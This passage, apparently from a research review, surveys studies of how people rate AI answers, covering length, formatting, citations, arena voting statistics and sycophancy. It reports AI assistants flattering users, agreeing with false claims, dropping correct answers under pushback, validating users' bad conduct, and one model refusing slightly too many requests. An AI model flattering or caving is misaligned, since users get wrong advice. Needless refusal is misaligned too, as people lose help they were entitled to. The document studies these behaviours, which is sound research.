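Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowd's rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. The experts' rating fell by 133 points when the length was halved and by 270 when major errors were introduced. It is reasonable to prefer the longer of two correct answers, since 50 words leave less room for useful advice. But the crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one about 58 per cent of the time.

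Wu and Aji conclude that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones. For human judges, the evidence about grammar is weak. The crowd rated answers with major errors only 10 points above those with grammatical mistakes, which is close to an even split, and the experts rated them more than 200 points below. The experts' ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, which also served as judges, penalised bad grammar much more heavily than the crowd did.

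Inattention, more than fluency, may explain why the crowd did so badly. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and combining flute-playing with yoga. No one needs expertise to doubt that advice, so many raters were probably not reading closely, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Someone with her own money at stake would presumably read more carefully, but she would also face subtler mistakes, such as a missing exception to a tax rule, which careful reading alone may not reveal.

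One remedy is to ask about accuracy separately, so that raters can credit an answer's style without also calling it true. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4's evaluations improved, but the crowd's did not improve significantly. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, while the experts rated them 1040 and 787. A separate question about accuracy does not help raters who haven't noticed the errors. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters did not keep accuracy separate from relevance even when told to.

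### Style without knowledge

Two studies from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, found that people favoured fluent answers containing the AI systems' own mistakes, not ones added by researchers. Those systems are now several generations old, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller, freely available models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers. At the time, many people hoped this would be a cheap way to match commercial systems. About 70 crowd raters compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70 per cent of the imitations as equal or better.

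On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the imitation models did no better than the same models before the training, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was entirely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Imitation did improve accuracy when the researchers trained a model narrowly on the kind of factual question it would later face. The method could therefore pass on some knowledge, although broad imitation mainly passed on style.

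The experiment showed that a developer could cheaply copy ChatGPT's style without copying most of its knowledge, so readers can't treat that style as a reliable sign that a system is knowledgeable.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied people who knew the subject. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT. Of its answers, 52 per cent contained incorrect information and 77 per cent were wordier than the human answers. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answers overall, but chose ChatGPT's 35 per cent of the time and overlooked its misinformation 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked why they had preferred wrong answers, the programmers mentioned how comprehensive and well expressed the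 answers were. Twelve people are too few to give a reliable percentage for programmers in general, but the result suggests that some knowledge of a field only partly protects people from being misled by fluent answers.

### Counting citations

Many chatbots now search the web and attach sources to their claims. A citation could be much more useful to a novice than another paragraph, because it may let her check a claim she otherwise couldn't. If an answer cites the tax authority's page on selling a former home, she can open it and look for the word "depreciation".

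The number of citations may influence votes much as length does. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

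If voters had opened the links and penalised those that did not support the text, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage. Some irrelevant citations would have been hard to catch, because the cited pages were on related topics or the claims differed only slightly from the pages' content. The analysis is also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many citations may win because it covers more material, and most questions asked for things like analysis or recommendations, so voters had more than accuracy to consider. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would give stronger evidence.

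### Patients and physicians

A reader can sometimes spot a false statement or follow a link, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem repeatedly in *Between Knowledge and Care*, their study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes in China. They surveyed and interviewed 21 patients who had asked AI about their condition. Seven physicians then scored four systems' answers to 66 questions, taken largely from those the patients said they had asked.

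The patients rated AI at 9.05 out of 10 for convenience and 8.14 for general satisfaction. According to Chen and colleagues, patients tended to base their trust on how helpful and responsive an answer seemed. The physicians looked for accuracy, safety warnings and suitable disclaimers. They praised the clarity of many answers but noticed what was missing. One recalled an answer that listed the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop taking it before certain scans. Another had seen a balanced account of ketogenic diets that did not clearly warn patients with kidney disease against them. The average score was 99 out of 120 for factual questions and 88 for medication guidance.

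Chen and colleagues use "fluency illusion" to mean the impression of authority that polished language can create when the content does not justify it. This idea is a reasonable interpretation of the physicians' interviews, but the study did not test it. The patients never rated the answers that the physicians scored, so it is not known whether the same answer would have satisfied patients and alarmed physicians. The patients also had a safeguard because they used AI to prepare for seeing a doctor, and one said that he or she would always follow the doctor if the two disagreed. People who use a chatbot because they cannot reach a specialist lack that safeguard.

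### When length is a valid cue

Omissions are also the best reason to take length seriously. In the tax case, the correct answer is longer because it includes the exception for depreciation, which the wrong answer leaves out. Rules with exceptions take more words to state, so where the typical mistake is an omission, the longer answer will often be better. Complexity can be a good sign for similar reasons. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones.

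Length is a less useful cue when a system writes long answers out of habit. ChatGPT's answers to the programming questions were usually longer than the human answers, and more than half of ChatGPT's contained errors. The people asking had accepted the human answers. If those answers were mostly right, a reader who always chose the longer answer would often have chosen the worse one. Comparing lengths may be fairer within a single system. If a chatbot that normally writes 100 words on a tax question writes 200, the question may be more complicated than usual.

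People seem to consider the kind of question when they judge an answer's length. In the *Search Arena* votes, the association between length and winning was less than half as strong for simple factual lookups as for all questions together, which makes sense because a fact such as the date of an election takes only a few words to state. But a novice may not know whether her question is simple. "Do I owe tax on the profit?" seems to need only a one-word answer, and only someone who already knew about depreciation would expect a longer one.

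## Formatting and length in public comparison votes

Most of the experiments on length gave recruited participants questions that researchers had chosen. On an arena, a public website for comparing AI systems, visitors write their own prompts. Two models answer each prompt side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Some arenas also let visitors vote that both answers are bad. Visitors can usually ask follow-up questions before voting, and they see the models' names only afterwards, so a well-known name cannot influence the choice.

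Arena votes are especially useful for studying formatting because a program can count the headings, bold type and lists in a very large number of answers. Chatbots often write these in Markdown, a simple notation that a chat window displays as formatted text.

### How style enters the ratings

Arenas turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for contests between pairs. It gives each AI model one number for its strength, written β (beta), and calculates the probability that model A beats model B from the difference between their strengths:

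P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two models are equally strong, the difference in their strengths is 0 and each should win half the time. Raising e to the power of the difference gives the odds, the number of wins A should have for each win by B. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If B's odds against a third model, C, are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, so A should win about 86 per cent of the time, even if no visitor has compared A with C. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

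A model can earn a high β through better content, more attractive presentation or both. To separate them, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the formula. LMSYS was the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. The new version, called style control, is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_length z_length + γ_headers z_headers + γ_bold z_bold + γ_lists z_lists)

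Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ (gamma) is a coefficient for how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length, the calculation starts from

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

where length is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens comes to about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but to 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The same formula applies to the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. LMSYS then rescaled each result so that a z of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of the difference between two answers on that feature.

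The calculation can separate γ from β because the length and formatting of a model's answers vary. If a usually terse model wins more often than its record predicts when it writes at length, γ_length goes up. β stands for how the model would do against answers with the same length and formatting as its own. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and γ_length is 0.249, as LMSYS found. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, leaving 0.156, so A should win only about 54 per cent of votes between answers of equal length.

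### Chatbot Arena in 2024 and 2025

Length was the dominant style factor in the 2024 analysis, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between otherwise equal answers, an advantage of one standard deviation in length gave a win rate of about 56 per cent, while the same advantage in lists gave about 51 per cent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists and the list term picked up some of the association between length and votes.

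Some small models fell sharply once LMSYS controlled for style. GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while the larger Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected some of these models more than the small coefficients suggest. GPT-4o mini fell to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length, and to 11th when it controlled only for formatting.

A writer for the newsletter Interconnects read some of the votes and noticed another possible reason for GPT-4o mini's success. According to *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, the model had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, but its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so unless the formula has a separate term for them, it will wrongly count some votes against refusals as votes for length and lists.

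In April 2025 the platform, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which used a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. However, these simple win rates include any difference in quality between the models that wrote cheerfully and those that did not. In the full formula, which allows for that difference, no tone coefficient exceeded 0.05 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emoji made almost no difference.

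Tone can also coincide with errors. LMArena (now Arena) illustrates a negative tone with a riddle: Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, so how many sisters does Sally have? The chatbot criticises the wording of the question and then concludes that she has seven. The correct answer is one. A voter who rejected the chatbot's answer might have disliked its tone, its arithmetic or both, and nobody could tell which from the vote. Very negative answers still beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to people who had asked a chatbot to "roast" them.

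### Bold type in French votes

The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study started from 137,293 votes in French for one answer over the other. Some people kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting and measured only that.

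They fitted the style-controlled formula several times, adding features each time. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature. All the figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
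| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

These percentages are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in win rate are smaller. Two otherwise equal answers have odds of 1 to 1. If one has a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold, its odds become 1.19 to 1 using the middle column's figure, so it should win 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54 per cent of the time. Using the final column's 11 per cent, it should win just under 53 per cent of the time.

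The shrinking figures show how much the features overlap. An answer with many bold phrases also tends to be long and to have headings and lists, so when Zilinskas and colleagues tested bold alone, their estimate included the effects of those features too. The last column uses slightly fewer votes than the others (127,092), but this does not explain the drop, because on those same votes the figure for bold was 20.4 per cent when only the other formatting features were included with it. The coefficient for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero.

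Varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than any formatting feature. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so 40 different words out of 50 would score 0.8. Unlike simpler measures, this one hardly depends on an answer's length. The association fits the earlier finding that users often preferred answers with complex vocabulary, although varied vocabulary is not always difficult. It may also reflect content, since an answer that deals with the specifics of a question will use more specific terms.

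A small advantage in each vote can move a model a long way in a ranking. Odds of 1.19 to 1 correspond to about 30 Elo points. A model that uses bold heavily has that advantage in most of its comparisons, and 30 points can span many places where models have similar ratings. After the full adjustment for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved ten ranks or more. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

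Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues examined separately. The association ranged from 15 per cent higher odds of winning in education to 64 per cent in politics, with 36 per cent in health and 44 per cent in law. The researchers warn against reading much into the order because some of the groups are small, so the figures are weak evidence on whether people rely more on bold when they find answers harder to check. Translation was the only kind of task in which bold was associated with losing. There is little reason to emphasise anything in a translation, and the result could be chance.

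The association between bold type and votes was much weaker in longer conversations. In the full model, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1 per cent higher odds when they voted after two or more. The associations with length and vocabulary fell much less. The researchers hypothesise that bold type matters most when voters have little else to go on. After a few follow-up questions, voters have seen how each system responds to corrections and whether it retains what they said. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or be more careful readers from the start.

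### A small sample in which length usually won

*What Wins a Vote?* suggests that length has a minor influence on votes, but a smaller set of votes from 2026 suggests a major one. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model. People at an academic conference and online then compared the chatbots' answers. In 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the time. It won 57 per cent of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since the voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off topic.

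The figures of 72 and 54 per cent measure different things. The 54 per cent is an estimate for a difference of one standard deviation in bold, with the models' strengths and other formatting held equal. The 72 per cent is a simple count that includes every difference between the answers, including which model wrote them. Some of the models in *RSI Arena* were bad at writing full answers. One gave answers of under 150 characters 21 per cent of the time, and another 24 per cent. People who preferred a full answer to such a short one may have had good reason. The 57 per cent for answers of similar length is more informative, though it too includes differences in quality.

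Huang and colleagues applied style control to their votes but could not determine precisely which feature mattered. In the first round, the coefficient was 0.17 for length (95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.37) and 0.22 for bold. In the second, after the agents had used the earlier votes to retrain their models, it was 0.39 for length and −0.01 for bold. Voters' tastes probably did not change that much in a week or two. The estimates used only 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second, and the models' style had changed in between.

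The rankings of the features differ even between large studies. Length ranked far ahead of bold on Chatbot Arena in 2024, while bold ranked slightly ahead of length on Compar:IA in 2026. The disagreement is partly due to method. LMSYS used relative differences between answers, whereas Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute ones, so 20 extra tokens counted the same in the latter analysis whether the answers were short or long. The two sets of coefficients are therefore not directly comparable. The common findings are that longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, and that each feature's share of the advantage is hard to determine.

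### Whether the votes show that people are misled

Votes alone do not show that bold type and length trick people into choosing worse answers. In two imaginary arenas, one French and one German, the answer with more bold could win 54 per cent of the time for different reasons. French voters always recognise the better answer, which has more bold in 54 per cent of pairs, perhaps because models that understand a question are better at picking out the main points. In the German arena, bold has nothing to do with quality. Voters there recognise the better answer 92 per cent of the time and go by the bold type in the other 8 per cent, so they also choose the answer with more bold 54 per cent of the time (half of 92, plus 8).

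An analyst with only the votes and the counts of bold phrases could not tell these arenas apart. Bold has a cue validity of 54 per cent in the French arena, where it misleads nobody, and 50 per cent in the German one, where 4 per cent of votes go to the worse answer because of it. Even on the pessimistic reading, an effect of this size on its own changes few votes for the worse, although it could do more harm where the answers differ greatly in style.

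Formatting can also help people, whether or not it signals quality. Someone skimming an answer about a drug may appreciate a bold warning not to take it with alcohol. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of teaching materials in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people, on average, to remember and apply what they had read. Learning from one text differs from choosing between two, but the finding suggests that the bold text people prefer can be useful to them.

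In the French votes, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 45 per cent among shorter answers, but by only 6 per cent among longer ones. Voters may have wanted enough detail to answer the question and cared less about anything beyond that. The pattern would also fit voters who merely want an answer to look substantial. In the controlled experiments described earlier, longer explanations raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is thus better evidence that length can mislead than that bold text can, but most of the evidence on length comes from experiments, not arenas.

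If style mainly misled voters, removing its influence should produce a ranking that agrees better with benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks and found no such improvement. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven. For the 38 models they could match to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.70 for the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 for the fully adjusted one.

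The differences are small enough to be chance, and the comparison with the index leaves out some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3. Benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming are also weak evidence of which model gives the best advice on a rental dispute. The result doesn't show that formatting is a good sign of ability. But if style control removed only bias and left the voters' judgement of quality, the adjusted ranking should have done better, and it did not. The adjustment may remove some of the voters' sound judgement along with their mistakes.

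In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, Caoui (2025) used Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much users value a model's abilities and the style of its answers. Caoui then calculated how much better off users became between July 2024 and July 2025 as new models appeared. For the average user, 61 per cent of the gain came from improvements in model intelligence, which Caoui measured mainly by benchmark scores. The share was 71 per cent for coding and 68 per cent for mathematics. For practical guidance, style accounted for 44 to 47 per cent of the gain, depending on whether users choose a system for each question or stay with one company.

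Voters respond to ability. Caoui estimates that a model scoring ten points higher on a 100-point index of benchmarks would win about 58 per cent of decisive votes against an otherwise equal one. Voters also preferred answers in a neutral tone to tentative ones and, by a much smaller margin, to assertive ones. This fits the earlier experiment on tone, in which plain wording influenced people most.

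The figure of 61 per cent depends on what counts as style. Caoui's main analysis counted length as style, but Caoui warned that people who choose longer answers may be choosing more complete and accurate ones. If so, the true share for intelligence is higher. The remaining 39 per cent does not measure deception, since someone who finds an answer clearer or more pleasant to read is better off. Many users of such sites are engineers and researchers, who may notice differences in ability that other users would miss.

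An arena could settle much of this with an experiment that showed some voters an answer with formatting and others the same words without it. Any difference in the votes would have to come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. To find out whether formatting misleads people, the arena would also need questions with known answers, to count how often formatting led voters to the wrong one.

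### Voters who become harder to satisfy

People might learn to see past style as they gain experience with AI, and their standards seem to change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout, so improvements to the models could not explain any change in people's verdicts on a pair.

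For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. It also appeared among the same voters over time, as far as internet addresses can identify them. New voters in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than new voters in 2023 had been. People had probably become used to better systems and come to expect more from all of them.

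Voters rejected both answers more often during 2024, but when they did pick one, they chose the model with the higher overall rating about two-thirds of the time throughout the year. Experience seems to have made them stricter about what is good enough without changing how they choose between two answers.

That does not quite show that voters failed to become better judges of accuracy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the votes to work out which model was stronger, so any constant bias toward long or well-formatted answers would be part of the measure. They also could not check whether experienced voters pay less attention to bold type and lists, because the public record they used contains the length of each answer but not its text.

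## Agreement and flattery

Whether an answer agrees with the reader depends on what she already thinks, unlike its length or headings. Suppose the woman with the tax return had told both chatbots that, after ten years in the house, she assumed the whole profit was exempt. Even if the wording of both answers stayed the same, the wrong one would become more appealing to her because it would confirm her view, while the right one would contradict it.

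### Sycophancy and friendliness

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. The simplest is agreeing with a false claim. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants, all since replaced, on questions with known answers. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also gave up some correct answers when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

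A chatbot can also praise poor work. The same assistants commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user said she liked it or had written it, and less favourably if she said she disliked it, even though the quality of the work was the same.

Validation of someone's conduct is harder to detect, because there is often no agreed fact to check it against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call it social sycophancy. The Decoder describes a case from their research of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. A chatbot can validate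 people even while contradicting them, for example by telling a user who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic if it still corrects the user. It could tell the woman that many people make the same assumption and that she is right about most of the gain, but that she owes tax on the depreciation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim, preference or view of herself calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. Developers may find warmth and accuracy hard to combine, since models trained to be warm can become less accurate.

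### Why agreement looks like competence

A person who believes something will think that an adviser who says the same is right. If the woman is 80 per cent sure that the whole profit is exempt, then to be consistent she must also be 80 per cent sure that the chatbot that says so is right, and give the other chatbot only a 20 per cent chance of being right.

A person who is 80 per cent sure of her own answer to a question can use it to judge which adviser knows more. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, and she thinks any adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or poor (right half the time). She expects a good adviser to agree with her 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one 50 per cent of the time. If an adviser agrees with her, the probability that it is good rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it disagrees, the probability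 falls to 34 per cent.

This reasoning is sound if she has good grounds for her 80 per cent, but Goldman's novice lacks such grounds. Real users often trust a hunch more than they should, much as participants in the climate experiment Anderson described trusted experts whose message suited their values.

For agreement to be evidence that an adviser is good, the adviser must also have reached its answer independently of the user. Suppose the user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good, poor or a flatterer that agrees with whatever she says. A flatterer is certain to agree, while a good adviser has a 74 per cent chance of agreeing and a poor one has a 50 per cent chance. If the adviser agrees, the probability that it is good is 0.74 / 2.24, or 33 per cent, the same as before it answered.

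A user could make the answers somewhat more independent of her opinion by leaving it out of the question. This works less well if the system already has information about her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before her message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

People do not seem to discount agreement in this way. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called an AI that had taken their side "objective", "fair" or "honest". They mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had supported them as when it had criticised them, according to a preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

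### Agreement in the votes of raters

The idea that human ratings reward sycophancy rests largely on Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF, a set of pairwise comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd raters for preference training. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or better matched to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, using a formula much like the one used for style control in arenas.

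Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement was one modest influence among many. The analysis did not distinguish between agreeing with users who were right and agreeing with users who were wrong.

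Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta made that separation in October 2026 by using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by people in five countries.

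The table shows, in percentage points, how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers being compared were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 or 53 per cent in Community Alignment. Part of that preference was justified, since raters favoured agreement with true factual claims. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach AI to flatter them because they like being agreed with.

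The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the worrying one. Voters there had usually made the claim themselves, whereas crowd raters in HH-RLHF were asked only to imagine having written the request. People may be more drawn to agreement when their own conduct is in question. But arena answers usually come from two different models, and the more agreeable model may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement.

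Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic answers with correct ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. To make the sycophantic answers as appealing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and picked the best using a preference model, which predicts raters' choices. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a short correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. When the correct answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

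Both percentages describe a preference model's scores, not people's choices. The 95 per cent may also reflect length and detail as much as agreement, because the bare correction gave no reasons. When Sharma and colleagues showed the sycophantic answer and the explained correction to crowd raters without internet access, the raters tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

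The raters were also not the people who held the misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could tell a persuasive falsehood from a persuasive correction, not whether people prefer to hear that they are right. To test that preference, researchers would need to have people with a false belief choose between an answer that confirms it and an equally well-written one that corrects it.

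### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues came closer to that situation by asking people about their own conflicts. Their preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said otherwise. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. A hidden instruction told the AI to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

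Participants who received the supportive replies rated them higher in quality. The difference was 9 per cent in both of the preprint's experiments and ranges from 9 to 15 per cent in the published version, which adds an experiment. In the live conversations, it was about half a point on a seven-point scale. These participants also trusted the AI's capability 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The figures for trust and future use are the same in both versions of the paper.

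The supportive replies also changed how people judged themselves. After the live conversations, participants who had talked to the supportive AI rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also gave their AI better ratings.

Friendliness does not seem to explain the ratings. One experiment tested supportive and critical replies in two styles, one warm and informal, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect of its own on perceived quality, trust or willingness to return. Warmth only reduced the advantage that supportive replies had over critical ones in perceived integrity, so a critical reply may lose less trust if it is warm.

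The results are harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They left it out because they found that participants often took neutral replies as support. Participants may have been marking down an AI that condemned them as much as rewarding one that praised them. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and fixed the AI's verdict before participants described them. Some of the people it condemned had presumably done nothing wrong and were right to think poorly of its advice.

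### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI. Every condition used the same underlying model and the same instructions on tone and formatting. In the neutral condition, a second step removed validating language from each draft reply.

In one experiment, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three systems, labelled only Model A, Model B and Model C. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. When asked which system they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance.

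People who chose the sycophantic system were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

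Many of these participants wanted a sympathetic conversation and chose the system that gave them one, so they apparently did not mistake agreement for expertise. The woman in the tax case, by contrast, wants to know what she owes.

However, people may act on advice from a system they chose for its company. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 participants, some of whom were assigned to talk regularly with an AI about situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those with a sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one did, and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

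### Accuracy under pressure and approval

Few experiments measure both how accurate a system is and how much people like it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both, but in separate tests. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive but could still raise concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

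The table shows the personas' percentage scores on standard tests. In the test under pressure, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong or alternative answer. The two accuracy columns are not comparable because they come from different sets of questions.

| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Replies that validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | 50.1 |
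| Baseline | 54.3 | 59.6 | 78.4 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | 94.3 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | 94.3 |

All four personas did about equally well when nobody argued with them, so the instructions had changed whether the model kept to an answer, not how much it knew. The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often, but one gave way on facts much more easily than the other. A user therefore can't tell from a chatbot's supportive manner how readily it will abandon a correct answer.

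In the first of two user studies, 200 people talked with one of the personas about whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, participants gave the objective persona average ratings of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. They also found the objective persona less respectful than any other persona, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

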